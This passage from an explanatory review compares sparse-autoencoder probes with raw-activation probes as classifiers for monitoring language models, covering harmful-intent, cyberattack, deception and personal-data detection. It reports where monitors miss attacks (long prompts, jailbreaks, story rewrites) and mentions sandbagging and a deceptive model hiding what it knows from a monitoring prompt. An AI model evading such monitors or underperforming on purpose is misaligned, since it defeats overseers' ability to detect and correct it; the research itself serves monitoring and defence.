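4. The SAE represents spurious correlations just as well as the true signal, so a sparse probe has no particular tendency to choose the true signal.

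The Google DeepMind team guesses that several of these explanations are at work. If the concepts are unclean or missing, better SAE training might fix the problem. If harmful intent does not reduce to a few concepts, the problem may be fundamental, since this is the kind of concept people want SAEs to isolate. Harmful intent might also be a vague category that depends on the labelers' values, but the team finds it odd, in that case, that a dense probe carries over so well from one collection of prompts to another.

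The reconstruction probes help to choose between these explanations. Missing directions would directly explain why these probes did worse on new data. The complexity of harmful intent can't be the only cause, because the probes could use every latent. Unclean latents are not a sufficient explanation either, because an SAE can divide an activation into awkward pieces and still rebuild it accurately.

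The fourth explanation better accounts for the sparse probe matching the dense probe than for it doing worse. Raw activations also contain the spurious correlations, and a dense probe can learn them just as easily. If the SAE represented everything equally well, the sparse probe would lose its expected advantage but would have no obvious reason to do worse. Smith and colleagues note that one could remove latents that look spurious before training the probe. They had in effect already done this by cleaning the formatting, which helped both kinds of probe.

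### The dispute over what the test measures

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and co-wrote the post, saw the experiment as a test of two early hopes for SAEs, that they would represent concepts crisply and that they would break an activation down completely. He thought a crisp and complete decomposition should have produced better probes. He thought the experiment did not test a third hope, that SAEs would reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for, and he still considered that hope promising.

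Marks disagreed, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise much better. The earlier example of 400 weak cues is such a case. On this view, the sparse probes' failure is weak evidence about the quality of the SAEs.

Nanda replied that if the reason to use SAEs is practical, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted performance slightly worse than the dense probe's. But he thought that "a gap implies failure to find the right concepts", either because harmful intent is not a real concept inside the model or because the SAEs are poor. He added that members of his team disagreed about how much weight to give the result.

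Nanda's first alternative partly supports Marks's point. If the model has no single concept of harmful intent, an SAE that describes the model faithfully will not have a latent for it, and a large gap in sparse probing would not be due to a flaw in the SAE. The size of the gap alone therefore cannot show whether the SAE is flawed.

The reconstruction result is harder to dismiss. A complete SAE would rebuild each activation exactly, so a linear probe on its output would lose no performance. The drop of 0.048 is evidence that these SAEs were missing information that mattered for the task, whether or not classifiers with few inputs generalise well. Marks accepted poor reconstruction as a reason to think less of SAEs in particular, at least for anyone who had expected them to do better.

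Marks also thinks the lesson should extend beyond SAEs. He counts a linear probe used purely as a classifier as ordinary machine learning, because its user does not need to understand what its direction means. If such a probe performs best, he concludes that the task has less need for interpretability of any kind. This distinction matters little to an operator choosing a detector, since the dense probe was more accurate whether or not it counts as interpretability.

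In the experiment Marks would consider fair, a person reads the latents and decides which ones the classifier may use. His example in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (2025) is SHIFT, a method from his earlier work on sparse features. The task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using training data in which every professor was male and every nurse female. An ordinary classifier learned to detect gender. With SHIFT, the researchers identified the internal features related to gender, removed them and retrained the final classification step. The retrained classifier detected profession, even though the researchers had used no biographies of male nurses.

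Marks later learned that deleting gendered words from the biographies before training works about as well on this task. He also concedes that anyone free to collect more balanced data would get better results that way than with SHIFT. His *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* (2025) proposes, as a rule of thumb, that interpretability is unlikely to beat standard methods when a problem is easy to observe in a model's inputs and outputs and good data are available. It might help when the only available data contain a misleading cue. One of his examples is a collection of chest X-rays in which all the pneumonia cases come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another.

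By that rule, DeepMind's task was poorly suited to showing an SAE advantage. The team had thousands of labelled prompts and could remove the misleading formatting after noticing it. The team also selected the latents for its sparse probes automatically, so the experiment did not test whether human judgement about latents would have improved the probes.

### How far the result extends

The dense probe had an OOD AUROC of 0.999, so no other method could have beaten it by more than 0.001. The finding that SAE probes lost still holds, but the experiment cannot rule out that they have an advantage on harder problems, where dense probes make more mistakes.

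The score also doesn't guarantee that the dense probe would work well in deployment. If one harmless prompt in every 1,000 scored above all the harmful ones, the AUROC would still be 0.999, but the probe would catch no harmful prompts at any threshold that kept the false positive rate below 0.1%. An operator may need a false positive rate about that low when harmful prompts are rare.

Later work by members of the same team confirms that harder problems exist. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult partly because a request to attack a system can closely resemble a legitimate question about defending one. They chose each probe's threshold on validation data, with a heavy penalty for flagging ordinary prompts, and then counted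 the attacks that each probe missed:

| Type of attack prompt | Linear probe averaged over all tokens | Probe chosen for further tests |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 14% | 9% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 99% | 3% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | 70% | 2% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories by another model | 48% | 42% |

The chosen probe passes each activation through a small neural network and gives the most weight to the most relevant tokens within short windows. The linear probe averages its score over the whole text, so a few harmful sentences in a prompt of hundreds of thousands of tokens hardly affect the result. It was also trained only on much shorter prompts. These figures show that the near-perfect result on harmful intent does not extend to harder conditions. They are miss rates at one threshold, so they do not contradict the AUROC of 0.999 on a different task. Kramár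 and colleagues say all their classifiers are far from saturating the task. Every probe they compared reads raw activations, so their results do not show whether a sparse code would help where there is more room for improvement.

The original experiment also covers only one concept, one model and one main layer, and Smith and colleagues say they cannot confidently extrapolate to all out-of-distribution settings. They add that the comparison may be unfair in another way, because they used the SAEs to find the formatting differences and the dense probe benefited from the clean-up. Without it, that probe would presumably have learned the same differences and done worse on new data. They think they could have found the problem without SAEs given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets with simpler tools.

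Another objection, from a reader of the post, was that the labels reflect a human idea of harmful intent, while an SAE is supposed to find the concepts that the model itself uses. If the model's concept agrees with the human one in most cases but not all, a faithful SAE will have a latent for the model's version. A linear probe trained on human labels can then beat it by fitting the human version directly. The reader suggested that a fairer test would be to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. This is a good reason not to treat the result as conclusive about how well SAEs describe a model. It is a weaker defence of SAEs as detectors of harmful requests, because a detector needs to match the human idea of harm.

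All of these probes learned from labelled examples of harm, so the experiment does not test one-class anomaly detection. A Mahalanobis detector fitted only to harmless prompts might perform far worse on the same activations, because it has no labels from which to learn which direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### What the team deprioritised

In March 2025 the team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs as a method. It said that SAEs were not useless, kept them as one tool among others, and did not commit to abandoning them. It planned to spend the time comparing the internals of related models and studying models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before they answer.

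Smith and colleagues called their harmful-intent probing results disheartening but insufficient on their own to justify their change of direction. Other groups had reported disappointing results when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from a model or to steer its behaviour. The few clear successes against strong baselines tended to involve simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern used to search text). The team reasoned that if SAEs were a great advance, convincing uses should not be so hard to find. It said it might return to SAEs if it found an important and tractable research direction or if others solved some of the core problems.

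Nanda has been blunter in interviews. In *White-box Methods for AI Control*, an interviewer asked whether the team had given up on SAEs, and he answered "Basically" before explaining the background. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

The team reviewed the decision in December 2025 in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. It had predicted that an interpretable classifier would be more robust, and so that sparse probes would generalise better, but it now judged that this "by and large seems to have been false". A partial exception was a study in which SAE features seemed better for detecting personal information, although they did worse when the data were only in English. The team still regarded SAEs as a powerful way to discover unexpected things inside a model, such as a hidden goal, but it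 recommended building a labelled dataset when researchers already know what they are looking for. It said it had deprioritised SAEs because they were not useful enough to justify the amount of effort the field was putting into them.

The team also criticised its own methods. During 2024 it had measured progress mainly by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations for a given number of active latents. It came to think that this score was a poor measure of how useful an SAE was, and that tests on practical tasks would have led it to the same conclusion sooner. The review was part of a wider change of course, which Nanda (2025) described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as a move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards work that researchers can check on current models.

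The team continued to release SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, also from December 2025, introduced a large new collection for the Gemma 3 models but repeated that fundamental research on such tools remained a low priority. The release applies some lessons from the harmful-intent experiment. Each SAE trained on a base model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat version, as the team had recommended in its March post. The training also includes a penalty against latents that are active too often, similar to one the team had tested in that post.

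Google chose probes on raw activations for its own monitoring. Research by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that now screen for cyberattack requests in the public versions of Gemini. The most accurate arrangement in their tests used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the roughly 8% of prompts with intermediate scores to a language model for a second check.

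## Other comparisons trained on labelled examples

Google DeepMind's test covered a single concept, and its dense probe left almost no room for improvement. In a broader study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on 113 binary classification tasks. The tasks range from easy ones, such as recognising Python code, to hard ones, such as telling whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. A few, including detecting hate speech and toxic text, resemble the work of a safety monitor.

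### A test on 113 tasks

The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B's layer 20 activation at the last token of each text. The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or one million latents. For the raw-activation baselines, the researchers tried logistic regression, the three nonlinear classifiers described earlier, and logistic regression on the activation's leading principal components, which are the directions along which the training activations vary most.

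With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the SAE probes scored slightly lower than probes on raw activations, as the researchers had expected. Across the 46 datasets for which Kantamneni and colleagues list individual scores, logistic regression on raw activations averages about 0.015 AUROC more than a 128-latent probe on the better of two SAEs. The SAE probe scores higher on only one dataset, a set of true-or-false commonsense questions (0.708 against 0.695). The gap is widest on judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, where the raw-activation probe scores 0.891 and the SAE probe 0.823.

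The researchers then made the tasks harder in four ways, hoping that a ready-made set of concepts would help more. The fourth was covariate shift, where the kind of input changes but the concept to detect stays the same.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| **Scarce data** | 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain at any size |
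| **Class imbalance** | 19 shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | No average gain at any share |
| **Label noise** | 11 shares of wrong training labels, from 0% to 50% | No average gain at any share |
| **Covariate shift** | 8 tasks, each with 300 altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

The first three results held on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from a different group. The researchers did not repeat the fourth experiment there.

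### Measuring added value

For scarce data and class imbalance, "gain" refers to the selection test described earlier, in which validation data choose the probe. If P is the set of conventional methods and P⁺ the same set with SAE probes added, the added value of SAEs is

Δ = AUROC_test(pick from P⁺) − AUROC_test(pick from P)

If a conventional method scores best in validation in both cases, Δ is zero. If an SAE probe scores best, Δ is positive only when that probe also does better on the test data. Under standard conditions, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average Δ was slightly negative. In the harder conditions, SAE probes scored best in validation on up to 40 datasets, but there was still no average gain.

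Counting the datasets on which any SAE probe has the top test score would make SAE probes look better for reasons unrelated to SAEs. If eight SAE probes and one raw-activation probe were equally good, and their test scores differed only by chance, an SAE probe would come first on about eight datasets in nine. Nobody could take advantage of those wins, because the winning probe is known only after the test. A count also gives a win by 0.001 the same weight as a loss by 0.1.

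The added-value test is biased against SAE probes. Each extra probe is another chance for one to look good on validation data by luck, so adding several SAE probes at once can lower the test score even if they are as good as the other probes. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The slightly negative average therefore doesn't prove that SAE probes do harm. But direct comparisons between an SAE probe and a baseline also favoured the baseline, so the overall conclusion doesn't depend on the added-value test.

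A more serious worry is that the researchers used layer 20 because the conventional methods did best there, which gives those methods an advantage. Some concepts might have a clean latent at another layer but appear at layer 20 only as many weak cues, which would hurt a k-sparse probe more than a dense one. Using validation data to choose the layer separately for each method would remove this advantage.

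The same researchers had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion in a blog post covering just over 60 datasets. They reported that SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons across datasets and training-set sizes, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the training labels wrong, SAE probes could beat the baselines on more than 40% of the datasets. The researchers called SAE probes a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, but withdrew that conclusion after adding datasets, replacing win counts with the added-value test and building stronger baselines. Raw-activation probes could then do most of what had seemed special to SAEs, including exposing spurious correlations and, with an attention mechanism, using information from a whole text.

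### Wrong labels and foreign languages

One of the post's examples used CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single latent appeared to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where its output conflicted with the labels do look ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from the CoLA label for 25% of them.

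They then tested three classifiers against these corrected labels: the single latent, a 128-latent probe and logistic regression on raw activations. All three were about equally accurate overall. On the sentences that CoLA had mislabelled, the single latent did best and the raw probe worst. If overall accuracy is the same, the latent must do worse than the raw probe on the correctly labelled sentences. Its advantage on the mislabelled sentences may therefore not show resistance to label noise, since any classifier that follows the original labels less closely tends to produce the same pattern.

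The failure under covariate shift has a clearer cause. In the "living room" task described earlier, the altered test texts were in French. The best latent separated the English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on the French ones because it does not respond to the French phrase at all. The SAEs were trained mostly on English text. Removing latents that looked irrelevant helped on two of the three tasks the researchers examined, but recovered only a small part of the loss. The few-concepts hypothesis depends on latents continuing to track their concepts in new data, but the "living room" latent tracked an English phrase rather than the concept.

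### Detecting 500 concepts with one latent each

AxBench, a benchmark from Stanford University, includes a test in which methods must detect each of 500 concepts in text. Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* gives the following averages over two layers in each of two models:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between the average activations of the two classes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe on raw activations | 0.940 |
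| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| Single latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Classifier on word counts | 0.914 |
| Single latent chosen by its description | 0.695 |

Most of the SAE's deficit comes from choosing the wrong latent. A written description poorly predicts which latent will detect a concept, but a single latent chosen using labelled examples scores within 0.023 of a probe with thousands of weights. Selection matters similarly in the other AxBench task, steering a model's output towards a concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought SAEs close to a standard fine-tuning method by selecting and labelling latents with a supervised procedure.

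The detection scores may make every method look better than it is, though. Counting words works almost as well as the best latent, so the test mostly measures how well a method recognises vocabulary. A monitor for something like deception can't rely on vocabulary, because a lie may use the same words as an honest answer.

### Deception

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) cites DeepMind's study and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) as evidence that SAE probes generalize less well to new data than raw-activation probes.

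A later comparison found that the two performed almost equally well. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 27B using examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. Their SAE had 131,072 latents. To estimate a ceiling for each test, they asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, then trained a new probe on its activations at that point, using labels from the test set. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression.

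| Kind of lie | Raw activation | Sparse code | Ceiling, raw | Ceiling, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong multiple-choice answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

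The two probes mostly tie, and neither works. On three of the four tests, both are close to chance or below it. On the fourth, they rate an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie about two times in three. The ceilings are nearly the same for the sparse code and the raw activations, so the sparse code keeps most of the relevant information, at least after the follow-up question. Both probes fail because the direction they learn from the lies in the training data does not separate the lies in the tests from honest answers.

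The SAE helped most with a weaker method, which scores each answer along the line between the average honest and average deceptive activation. On a model's false claims about itself, this method's score rose from 0.53 on raw activations to 0.63 on sparse codes. Like Euclidean distance, the method depends on the basis. Logistic regression scored 0.67 on both raw activations and sparse codes, so the SAE did not improve it. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, and differences of a few hundredths may be noise.

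If the difficulty lies in finding a direction that transfers, restricting which directions a probe can use may help. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, did this without an SAE. They trained probes on role-played deception with Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on two insider-trading scenarios and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They computed the 100 leading principal components of the training activations and had a language model describe each one from the texts at its two extremes and rate how likely it was to carry over to new situations. The final probe could use only the 19 components with the top rating.

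| Test | Full activation | 19 components chosen from descriptions | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Almost every method did well on the second insider-trading test. On the two harder tests, the 19 principal components with the most variance did much worse than the 19 chosen from descriptions, so the gain came from discarding the right components, not just from having fewer inputs. Switching to principal components would not have helped by itself, because keeping all of them only rotates the probe's inputs.

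This is close to the experiment that Marks considered a fair test of interpretability, except that a language model read the features instead of a person. It supports the idea that a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few sensible concepts. But the concepts came from principal components, which require no extra network. Yoo and Skapars did not run the same selection on SAE latents, so those might do better or worse. They also used only one model and one training set.

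### Personal data at Rakuten

The strongest result in favour of SAE probes comes from industry, and is the partial exception that DeepMind's team acknowledged in its December 2025 review. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of messages to its AI agents. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability technology, built detectors that classify every token using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, running alongside the main model. Goodfire trained the detectors on synthetic messages to protect users' privacy, but they had to work on real messages in English and Japanese.

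The SAE probes found more of the personal data in real messages than raw-activation probes did, and their performance fell less from synthetic to real data. They also beat attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, even though Goodfire had tuned the attention probes extensively.

The study's most prominent figures compare the SAE probe with prompting. The probe reached an F1 score of 96%, against 51% for the same Llama model when Goodfire prompted it to find the personal data. (F1 combines the share of personal data found with the share of alarms that are correct.) The difference shows how much information in the model's activations prompting fails to extract, but a raw-activation probe has access to the same information. DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task, was a stronger baseline. It matched the SAE probe at finding the exact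 boundaries of each item and beat it at finding at least half of each item.

The type of classifier may explain some of the SAE's lead. Goodfire used a random forest on the sparse codes and boosted decision trees on the raw activations. Both methods use decision trees, which normally split the data on one coordinate at a time, and this suits latents better than raw entries. A linear probe doesn't have this limitation, but Goodfire also tried logistic regression and chose the best classifier it found for each kind of input. The attention probes don't split on single entries either, and they also did worse than the SAE.

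Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from earlier ones. One is that its SAE had only eight times as many latents as the activation has entries, and it expects larger SAEs to generalise worse from small training sets. This explanation looks weak, because Kantamneni and colleagues found that width made little difference, and their smallest SAE had less than five times as many latents as the activation had entries. Two other suggestions are more plausible. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been unusually large, and classifying single tokens may suit SAEs better than classifying whole texts.

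Language may matter too. Goodfire trained its SAE on both English and Japanese text, so it could learn latents for both, unlike the SAEs trained mostly on English that failed on French. On data like the training set, SAE probes did best in Japanese and in the mixed setting, but not in English alone. This evidence is only suggestive, because the Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a different SAE.

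Goodfire and its customer Rakuten reported these results together, and both had an interest in success. Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with two Goodfire employees, mentions a recent $150 million funding round that valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. An episode summary on Podverse lists personal data among the detection tasks on which SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations. Nobody outside the two companies can repeat the test on Rakuten's messages. Even so, Goodfire published the unfavourable DeBERTa and English results, and Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

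Google's cyberattack probes for Gemini, by contrast, read raw activations. Goodfire prefers SAE probes to a fine-tuned DeBERTa partly because each further probe takes almost no extra compute to run, which is equally true of raw-activation probes. It claims one advantage for SAE probes in particular, which is that people can inspect their features to check that a detector has not learned a spurious correlation.

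## Pooling over tokens and its effect on sparse-code probes

A prompt of 200 tokens produces 200 activations at each layer, but a monitor needs one score for the whole prompt. Many of the probes described so far use only the last token's activation. This works only if the model has carried the relevant information forward to that token, which it may not do when the evidence is in the middle of a long message. The alternative is pooling, which combines all the tokens' activations into one vector or score.

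In two studies, from Anthropic and OpenAI, SAE probes outperformed probes on raw activations, but these results depend on pooling over tokens. Part of the reported advantage may therefore come from the extra tokens rather than the sparse basis.

### Why a maximum needs the right basis

The simplest rule is to average the activations. For a linear probe it makes no difference whether the averaging comes before or after the scoring:

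w · (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n = (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ)/n

Averaging over tokens works equally well in any linear basis, but it dilutes brief signals. A score of 5 on one of 200 tokens adds only 0.025 to the mean.

Max-pooling avoids the dilution by keeping each feature's largest value over all tokens, but the result depends heavily on what the features are. Suppose activations have two entries, and the model represents concept A as (1, 1), concept B as (1, −1) and the absence of both as (0, 0). An SAE has one latent for each concept. Here are three texts of two tokens each:

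| Text | Activations | Maximum of raw entries | Maximum of latents A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then neither | (1, 1), (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| B, then neither | (1, −1), (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| A, then B | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

If B is the harmful concept, a detector must separate the first text from the third. No classifier that uses only their raw maxima can do this, because the maxima are identical. The −1 that distinguishes B from A is lost from the maximum whenever another token has a larger second entry. But the maximum of latent B is 1 whenever B occurs in the text, regardless of the other tokens.

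A raw probe can still take a maximum over tokens if it scores each token first. With weights (0.5, −0.5), concept A scores 0 and concept B scores 1, so the largest token score is 0 for the first text and 1 for the other two. The SAE's advantage is that it has already learned thousands of candidate directions without labels, whereas the raw probe must learn its direction from labelled texts.

The sparsity of the code contributes little to the performance of max-pooled probes. ReLU and JumpReLU never reverse the order of two values, so a latent's maximum over tokens equals the activation function applied to its maximum pre-activation. Tillman and Mossing found that probes on max-pooled pre-activations performed about as well as probes on max-pooled latents.

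Max-pooling may also produce many false alarms on long texts, even with a threshold that works on short ones. Suppose a latent is active by accident on one harmless token in 1,000. If we treat tokens as independent, the chance that it is active at least once in n tokens is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 tokens and 63% for 1,000.

### Anthropic's biology classifier

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., October 2024) tested whether SAE probes could separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. The probes used middle-layer activations from two models, a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers likened their results to preliminary experiments that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

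The researchers trained the SAEs on a mixture with extra biology text so the dictionary would describe biology in more detail. This improved the SAE probes on every test set except the one they call "human". The other test sets were synthetic, like the training data.

Max-pooling made the SAE probes competitive with raw-activation probes. They scored higher on every synthetic set, although Bricken and colleagues describe the small model's SAE probes as only similar or perhaps slightly stronger. On the human set, using the last token worked better than max-pooling, and Claude 3 Sonnet's raw activations slightly outperformed its SAE features. The researchers suspect that the pooled probes overfitted. Max-pooling gives a probe about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, and the synthetic prompts contained spurious correlations that those latents could capture.

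The SAE's strongest result came from a synthetic set that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64. The SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw probe 0.90, a wider gap than on the untranslated version. This conflicts with Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that an SAE latent for "living room" did not respond to the French phrase. The two studies used different models and SAEs, and a pooled probe with many latents may still work when a few of them fail. Raw activations did better on the human set, so the evidence on generalisation is mixed even within Anthropic's study.

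Where SAE features did worse, the researchers could close the gap by adding information from the residual, the part of the activation the SAE does not reconstruct. A probe on the residual alone performed about as well as one on the features or on the raw activations. One possible reason is that the L1 penalty shrinks every active latent, which leaves part of each active feature in the residual.

### OpenAI's comparison on GPT-4o

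Tillman and Mossing ran a broader comparison in April 2025, using a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 latents and an average of 64 active per token. They fine-tuned the SAE on conversations but, unlike Bricken and colleagues, did not give it extra data on the subjects they wanted to detect. For each text, they took each latent's maximum activation over the tokens, then selected 1,000 latents by the usual rule and fitted a logistic regression to them.

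The evaluation covered four tasks. Two were detecting harassment and detecting violence in 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand. The third was recognising GPT-4o's wrong answers to factual questions chosen to be hard for it. This task used only questions that GPT-4o got right in all five sampled answers or wrong in all five, which removed cases where the model might have been guessing. The fourth was judging whether a film review was positive or negative.

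The max-pooled SAE probes beat raw probes on the last token at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers. Both the pooling and the SAE were necessary:

| | Raw activation | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|
| **Last token** | The baseline | Much worse than the max-pooled sparse code |
| **Maximum over tokens** | Worse than the baseline | Better than the baseline on three of the four tasks |

Taking the maximum of the raw activations over tokens failed, as the example with concepts A and B would suggest, although Bricken and colleagues had found that it helped on their synthetic prompts. In OpenAI's tests, Tillman and Mossing also scaled the raw activations to equal length and averaged them over tokens. Probes trained on these averages did substantially worse than probes trained on the last token.

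Film reviews were the exception, as the max-pooled SAE probe did worse than the last-token probes when there were few training examples. Tillman and Mossing think the model gathers most of the information about a review's sentiment at the last token, so the other tokens mainly add noise. An SAE probe on the last token alone did better than the max-pooled one, which supports this explanation.

The harassment test set has 149 positive and 373 negative passages, so an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02. The standard error of the difference between two probes is usually smaller because both are scored on the same passages, but a small difference on this task could still be due to chance.

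To test generalisation, the researchers varied the harassment and violence tasks by changing either the language, from English to other languages, or the format, between single messages and multi-turn conversations. They compared probes that performed equally well on familiar data. In two of the four cases, the max-pooled SAE probe did worse on the new data than the raw last-token probe. It did particularly badly when the language changed, while the results for all the methods were closer together when the format changed.

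### Asking the question before probing

The best method overall in OpenAI's study used raw activations and a single token. Tillman and Mossing call it prompted probing:

1. Place the monitoring question after the text, for example by asking whether the passage contains violence and requesting a yes or no.
2. Run the model on the text and the question together.
3. Take the raw activation at the last token, just before the model would answer.
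4. Apply a linear probe trained on labelled examples of such activations.

The question encourages the model to collect the relevant information at the last token. Prompted probing needed the fewest labelled examples of the methods studied, and with plenty of examples it performed about as well as max-pooled SAE probing. It matched or beat the ordinary last-token probe in all four tests on new languages and formats. With enough training data, it also outperformed using the model's own yes-or-no answer, especially at detecting wrong factual answers.

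Tillman and Mossing suggest that max-pooling an SAE's latents approximates the same process outside the model, by collecting evidence that remains spread across separate tokens. This would explain why combining the two methods gave little further improvement.

The drawback of prompted probing is that it needs a further run over the text. Putting the question last lets several questions share the computation for the text. Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing when an operator has the resources for the extra run, and SAE probes when it doesn't but can train an SAE. They warn that a model capable of deception might recognise the monitoring question and hide what it knows, a response that a probe without an added prompt can't trigger.

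### Attention probes

The raw probes in OpenAI's main comparison had only one token to work with. An attention probe can instead learn from labelled texts which tokens matter. According to Kramár and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the simplest version, which has two learned vectors, a query q and a value v, each as long as an activation. It computes a score in four steps:

1. For each token j, compute its relevance, q·xⱼ.
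2. Turn the relevances into positive weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function: αⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / (exp(q·x₁) + … + exp(q·xₙ)).
3. For each token, compute its evidence for the label, v·xⱼ.
4. Add up the evidence, weighted by relevance: α₁(v·x₁) + … + αₙ(v·xₙ).

Suppose a text has three tokens with relevances 0, 0 and 3 and evidence −1, −1 and 4. The weights are about 0.045, 0.045 and 0.909, so the score is 3.5, compared with 0.7 for a plain average. Training adjusts q and v together so that harmful texts score high and harmless ones low. If q is zero, every token gets the same weight and the score is a plain average. If one token's relevance is far above the rest, the score depends almost entirely on that token.

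Kantamneni and colleagues used attention probes to examine why Anthropic's result had not recurred in their own tests. One possibility was that Anthropic's single task belonged to the minority on which SAE probes win. Another was that its baselines were too weak, since the pooled baseline took the maximum of each raw entry. They compared pooled and single-token probes on a random sample of their datasets and counted how often the SAE probe won:

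| SAE probe | Raw-activation probe | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or pooled, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

The percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 datasets with listed scores. Pooling gave the SAE probes eight extra wins, but they lost five of those once the raw probes could also pool.

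The table below gives some of the largest changes in individual task scores with attention. The middle column is the best test score among six SAE probes, which cover two SAEs with and without pooling. Selecting the best test score biases the comparison in the SAE's favor.

| Task | Raw, last token | Best of six SAE probes | Raw, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
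| Whether a New York place is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Sadness in tweets | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.777 |
| Happiness in tweets | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 0.891 | 0.823 | 0.867 |

When the probes use only the last token, the SAE probe clearly beats the raw probe on the first four tasks. The attention probe beats the SAE probe on three of these tasks and matches it on the fourth. Over all 46 datasets, however, the attention probe averages only about 0.006 more than the last-token probe. It scores lower on 21 of them, usually by a small amount, and much higher on a handful.

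The same choice of baseline affects another positive result. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE probes beat raw-activation probes on safety-related datasets, but, as Kantamneni and colleagues note, they compared probes on pooled SAE features with raw-activation probes on a single token. Gallifant and colleagues also set each pooled latent to 1 if it passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this thresholding, the SAE probes got worse.

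### Limits of learned pooling

An attention probe has twice as many weights to learn as a linear probe, which could hurt its performance when examples are scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained 13 kinds of probe, including linear and SAE probes with several pooling rules, to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. With 1 to 10 examples of spam, training on all 1,750 ordinary emails rather than only as many as there were spam examples raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045. Attention probes had lower AUROCs in this unbalanced setting, although with balanced training data they often caught a large share of the spam at a 1% false positive rate. The SAE's pretrained directions may be more useful when there are too few labels to learn a pooling rule.

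Long texts cause a different problem. If one token has relevance 3 and 99,999 others have relevance 0, the softmax gives the relevant token a weight of only 0.0002. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes also raised too many false alarms on long prompts to Gemini. One of their replacements, MultiMax, passes each activation through a small neural network to get a vector y, scores y along several learned directions v₁, …, v_H, and adds up the largest score for each direction:

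maxⱼ(v₁·yⱼ) + … + maxⱼ(v_H·yⱼ)

A linear probe on max-pooled SAE latents has nearly the same form as MultiMax, since it computes a weighted sum of each latent's largest value across tokens. But MultiMax learns its directions from labelled examples of what it should detect, while an SAE learns them from unlabelled text. MultiMax therefore lets a raw-activation probe take maxima along learned directions, instead of for each raw entry as plain max-pooling does.

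### When pooling makes little difference

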